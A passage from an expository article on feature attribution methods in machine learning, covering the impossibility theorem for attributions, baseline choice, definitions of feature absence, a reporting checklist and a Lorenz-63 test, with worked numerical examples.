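A single feature is enough to show how the proof works. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2, and three models for $x \ge 0$:

$$f_1 = \tfrac{x}{2}, \qquad f_2 = \min(x, 1), \qquad f_3 = \min(x, 3 - x).$$

Each model outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives an attribution of 1. But within 0.5 of the input, $f_1$ rises, $f_2$ is flat and $f_3$ falls. If a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rises" with probability $p$, they are right with probability $p$ for $f_1$ and $1 - p$ for $f_3$, and these probabilities add up to 1.

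An attribution can also be negative when the output rises near the input. Adding $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ to a model changes nothing above $x = 1$, but it raises the output at the baseline by $c$ and so lowers the attribution to $1 - c$. With $c = 3$, the first model gets an attribution of $-2$, although its output still rises near the input. The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes it elsewhere to produce any chosen attribution.

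The gradients at the input are 0.5, 0 and $-1$, so they do distinguish the three models. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the gradient is reliable for questions that are local enough. It can fail over larger distances. For example, $f_2$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0.9$ but stops rising at $x = 1$.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, propose requiring that, near the input, the output rise as a feature increases if the feature's score is positive, and fall if the score is negative. They prove that, for differentiable classifiers, every method that meets this requirement gives scores with the same sign as the gradient. The usual axioms don't include the requirement, and completeness can conflict with it. When $c = 3$, for example, completeness forces the attribution to be $-2$ even though the function is rising.

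The impossibility theorem does not show that disagreement among attribution methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of this. The models in its proof are sums of one-feature functions, and all the methods it covers agree on those models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

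### The experiments and the remedy

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they concluded that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. Their proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baselines average to zero. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.9, which their stated conditions allow, the signs differ only about 1 per cent of the time.

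Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and tested whether the attributions predicted the direction of the network's response and whether the response was large. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost every case. Three local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input). On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing.

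The test of direction put methods with a baseline at a disadvantage, because it treated higher attributions as evidence that the output rises with the feature. That inference can be wrong even for a linear model. For $f = x$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of $-1$, the attribution is $-1$, although raising $x$ raises the output. Dividing the attribution by $x - b$ would give the right direction. Features below the baseline may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average input as its baseline than with every feature at its minimum, where no feature can be below the baseline. The experiments are good evidence against inferring the direction from an attribution alone, but they probably understate how much information attributions contain.

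Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, one can evaluate the model at random points near the input and look for a change. This test never detects a response that doesn't exist, and its chance of missing a real one is known if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, ten pixels of a watermark may change by 5 per cent, and the test looks for a 1 per cent change in an output that changes no faster than the pixels. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations detect such a response over 90 per cent of the time.

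That figure is too low for the worst case because it assumes the peak response is not near the edge of the tested range. If the peak is in a corner, a random point detects it with probability $(0.01/0.05)^{10}$, about one in ten million, and a 90 per cent chance of detecting it takes about 22 million evaluations. For a single feature, even the worst case takes only 11 evaluations. Direct queries therefore work very well for questions about one or two features, but random sampling soon becomes impractical for larger groups.

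### Are the axioms too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that completeness, dummy and linearity force different methods to give similar attributions. They write the model as its first-order Taylor expansion at the input plus a remainder $R$. The axioms fix the attributions for the linear part, so

$$A_i(f) = (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) + A_i(R).$$

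With a zero baseline, the first term is gradient × input. For features between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the length of the remainder's attribution vector by $\tfrac{1}{2} L n M$, where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature and $L$ limits how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. So if the model is nearly linear, all the methods the theorem covers nearly agree with gradient × input.

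For other models, the bound may allow large differences. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, gradient × input gives $(1, 1)$ and the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. The bound for the Shapley value is 2, which is larger than either vector. A ReLU network's curvature is undefined at the corners, and the curvature of a smooth approximation grows without limit as the approximation gets closer to the network.

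The theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, because no finite $L$ exists for it. Adding a ripple such as $0.001 \sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ changes a model's output by at most 0.001. But on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, it adds 1 to the slope in $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from the slope in $x_2$, so the attributions change by $(1, -1)$. Smaller and faster ripples make the ratio of attribution change to output change arbitrarily large.

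Taimeskhanov and Garreau's alternative keeps linearity and adds a continuity condition: as one model's outputs approach another's everywhere, so must its attributions. They begin with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. For the box $(a, b] \times (c, d]$, the first feature gets $d - c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. The second gets $b - a$ under the corresponding condition. Sums of such boxes can approximate any continuous model, which leads to

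$$A_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, t)\,dt, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 f(t, x_2)\,dt .$$

Each attribution is the average output when one feature is fixed and the other varies, a quantity statisticians call partial dependence. Other choices of boxes give other weighted averages of the model's outputs, including conditional expectations.

Because of this freedom, a feature that the model ignores can receive attribution. For $f = x_1$ at $(1, 1)$, the formulas give $(1, 1/2)$, so $x_2$ gets half as much as $x_1$. Subtracting the model's overall average of $1/2$ gives a more sensible $(1/2, 0)$. The framework permits this, since weights can be negative, but does not require it. Users must therefore make the choices that the dummy and completeness axioms would otherwise determine.

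### Changing the baseline

Even with all the usual axioms in place, the user must choose a baseline. Suppose a model computes revenue as price times units sold, $f = x_1 x_2$. For any baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give

$$A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - b_1)(x_2 + b_2), \qquad A_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_2 - b_2)(x_1 + b_1).$$

The table applies these formulas to a price of 3 and sales of 2 units, for a revenue of 6.

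| Baseline (price, units) | Baseline revenue | Attribution to price | Attribution to units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $(3, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $(2, 3)$ | 6 | 2.5 | $-2.5$ |
| $(4, 1)$ | 4 | $-1.5$ | 3.5 |

The attribution to price ranges from $-1.5$ to 3, and every axiom that the two methods satisfy holds in every row. The axioms apply to whichever baseline the user picks and don't specify which one to use. If the baseline is last year's figures, $(2, 3)$, the attributions correctly show that revenue stayed the same because a higher price made up for lower sales. Sarpong and Commey regard this dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour, and see a problem only when researchers present one result as canonical or don't state their baseline.

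*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate example from Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network estimates global mean temperature from a temperature map. With a baseline of 0°C, the attributions highlight the tropics and subtropics. When the baseline is the average map for 1850–1880, the attributions explain the warming since then and highlight land and midlatitude oceans.

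### What it means for a feature to be absent

The rules for removing features from a decomposition also define what it means for a feature to be absent in the Shapley value. One can set the absent features to the values of a single baseline, average over their values in the data, or average over their values conditional on the features still present. The last two give the same result when the features are independent.

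Marginal and conditional averages can give very different attributions when features are correlated. In the earlier example, $f = x_1$, and the data always have $x_2 = x_1$, with both features averaging zero. At $(1, 1)$, the marginal average, which ignores the value of the remaining feature, gives $(1, 0)$ because the model uses only $x_1$. The conditional average gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ because either feature alone is enough to predict the output.

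The first two definitions evaluate the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, which someone can exploit to hide discrimination. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and SHAP use, so its explanations look harmless. The conditional definition avoids such inputs, but it requires estimating which values are plausible, and errors in that estimate affect the attributions.

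### Five choices and a checklist

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey organise attribution methods by five choices: the definition of a feature's absence, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for conserving relevance. They argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share the choices that apply to them.

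They also rate 27 methods on nine axioms. The table shows some of these ratings, and "partly" means that the axiom holds only under extra conditions.

| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Symmetry | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × input | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
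| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Occlusion | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these ratings are wrong. Integrated Gradients is not continuous, because its attributions for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ jump. Gradient × input does satisfy symmetry, because interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes. Another table in the survey rates DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as unconditionally implementation invariant, but the networks $f$ and $g$ are a counterexample.

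The survey's checklist is more useful. It asks researchers to report:

1. the model and the output they are explaining
2. what counts as a feature, and how they processed the attributions for display
3. the baseline
4. the definition of absence, or the distribution of altered inputs
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and violates
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty
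8. a sanity check, such as whether randomising the model's weights changes the attributions
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. known ways in which the method fails in that setting.

Items 3 to 5 cover choices that the axioms mostly leave to the user. Readers of a complete report can see which comparison the numbers refer to, but they still have to judge whether it was the right one.

### A test with known equations

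Higgs and colleagues compared attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a small chaotic model of convection:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z .$$

The state circles within one of two lobes and sometimes crosses to the other. A ReLU network trained to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead did so almost perfectly. The system's equations show exactly how a small change in each starting value affects the true future state. Substituting these exact derivatives for the network's gave reference attributions for the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

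The seven tested methods fell into three groups, each closest to its own reference. Attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the others. The exception was a version of LRP that used the z⁺ rule in one layer. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value therefore reflected the change from the baseline well but local sensitivity poorly.

Much of this agreement is built in, because each reference uses the same formula as its method or a closely related one. If the network's derivatives are right, the attributions must be close to the reference. The test therefore measures how well the network learned the dynamics, and we cannot use it to tell whether one formula is better than another.

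Surprisingly, the explanations matched the physics least in the stable lobes, where the forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues suggest that small errors hardly grow there, so a network can forecast well even if its sensitivities are wrong. Part of the pattern may come from their error measure, which compares directions. Directions are easier to match where one kind of change dominates, as it does between the lobes. Still, an attribution can correctly describe a network that has learned the wrong relationships, because no axiom requires the model to match the world.

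The axioms also allow nonzero attributions to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help the model cancel noise. Suppose one sensor reads 5, a signal of 3 plus noise of 2, and a second sensor records only the noise. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal, and with a zero baseline the attributions are $(5, -2)$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, LRP and other methods for giving importance to such variables. The criticism is fair if the user wants to know which features are related to the target, but $-2$ is correct if the user wants to know what the model uses.

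### What the axioms still rule out

The same distinction offers a defence against the impossibility theorem. In the example with three models, an attribution of 1 correctly measures how much each model's output changed between baseline and input. The user goes wrong by treating it as a measure of how the output responds to small changes near the input. A method that violated completeness could get even the change between baseline and input wrong, and that error would come from the method, not the model.

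The axioms also support some conclusions about the model. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* proposes that the model should justify every feature in an explanation. The dummy axiom is a weak form of this requirement. If a method satisfies the axiom, a non-zero attribution proves that the model's output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. The auditor of the loan model can therefore conclude from a non-zero attribution to sex that the model uses sex, as long as the calculation is exact.

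A feature with zero attribution can still affect the output. For $f = x_1 - 2x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give $x_1$ zero, because its independent effect of 1 cancels its share of the interaction. Yet setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output from $-1$ to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistaken inference in a study of cancer trials, which inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.
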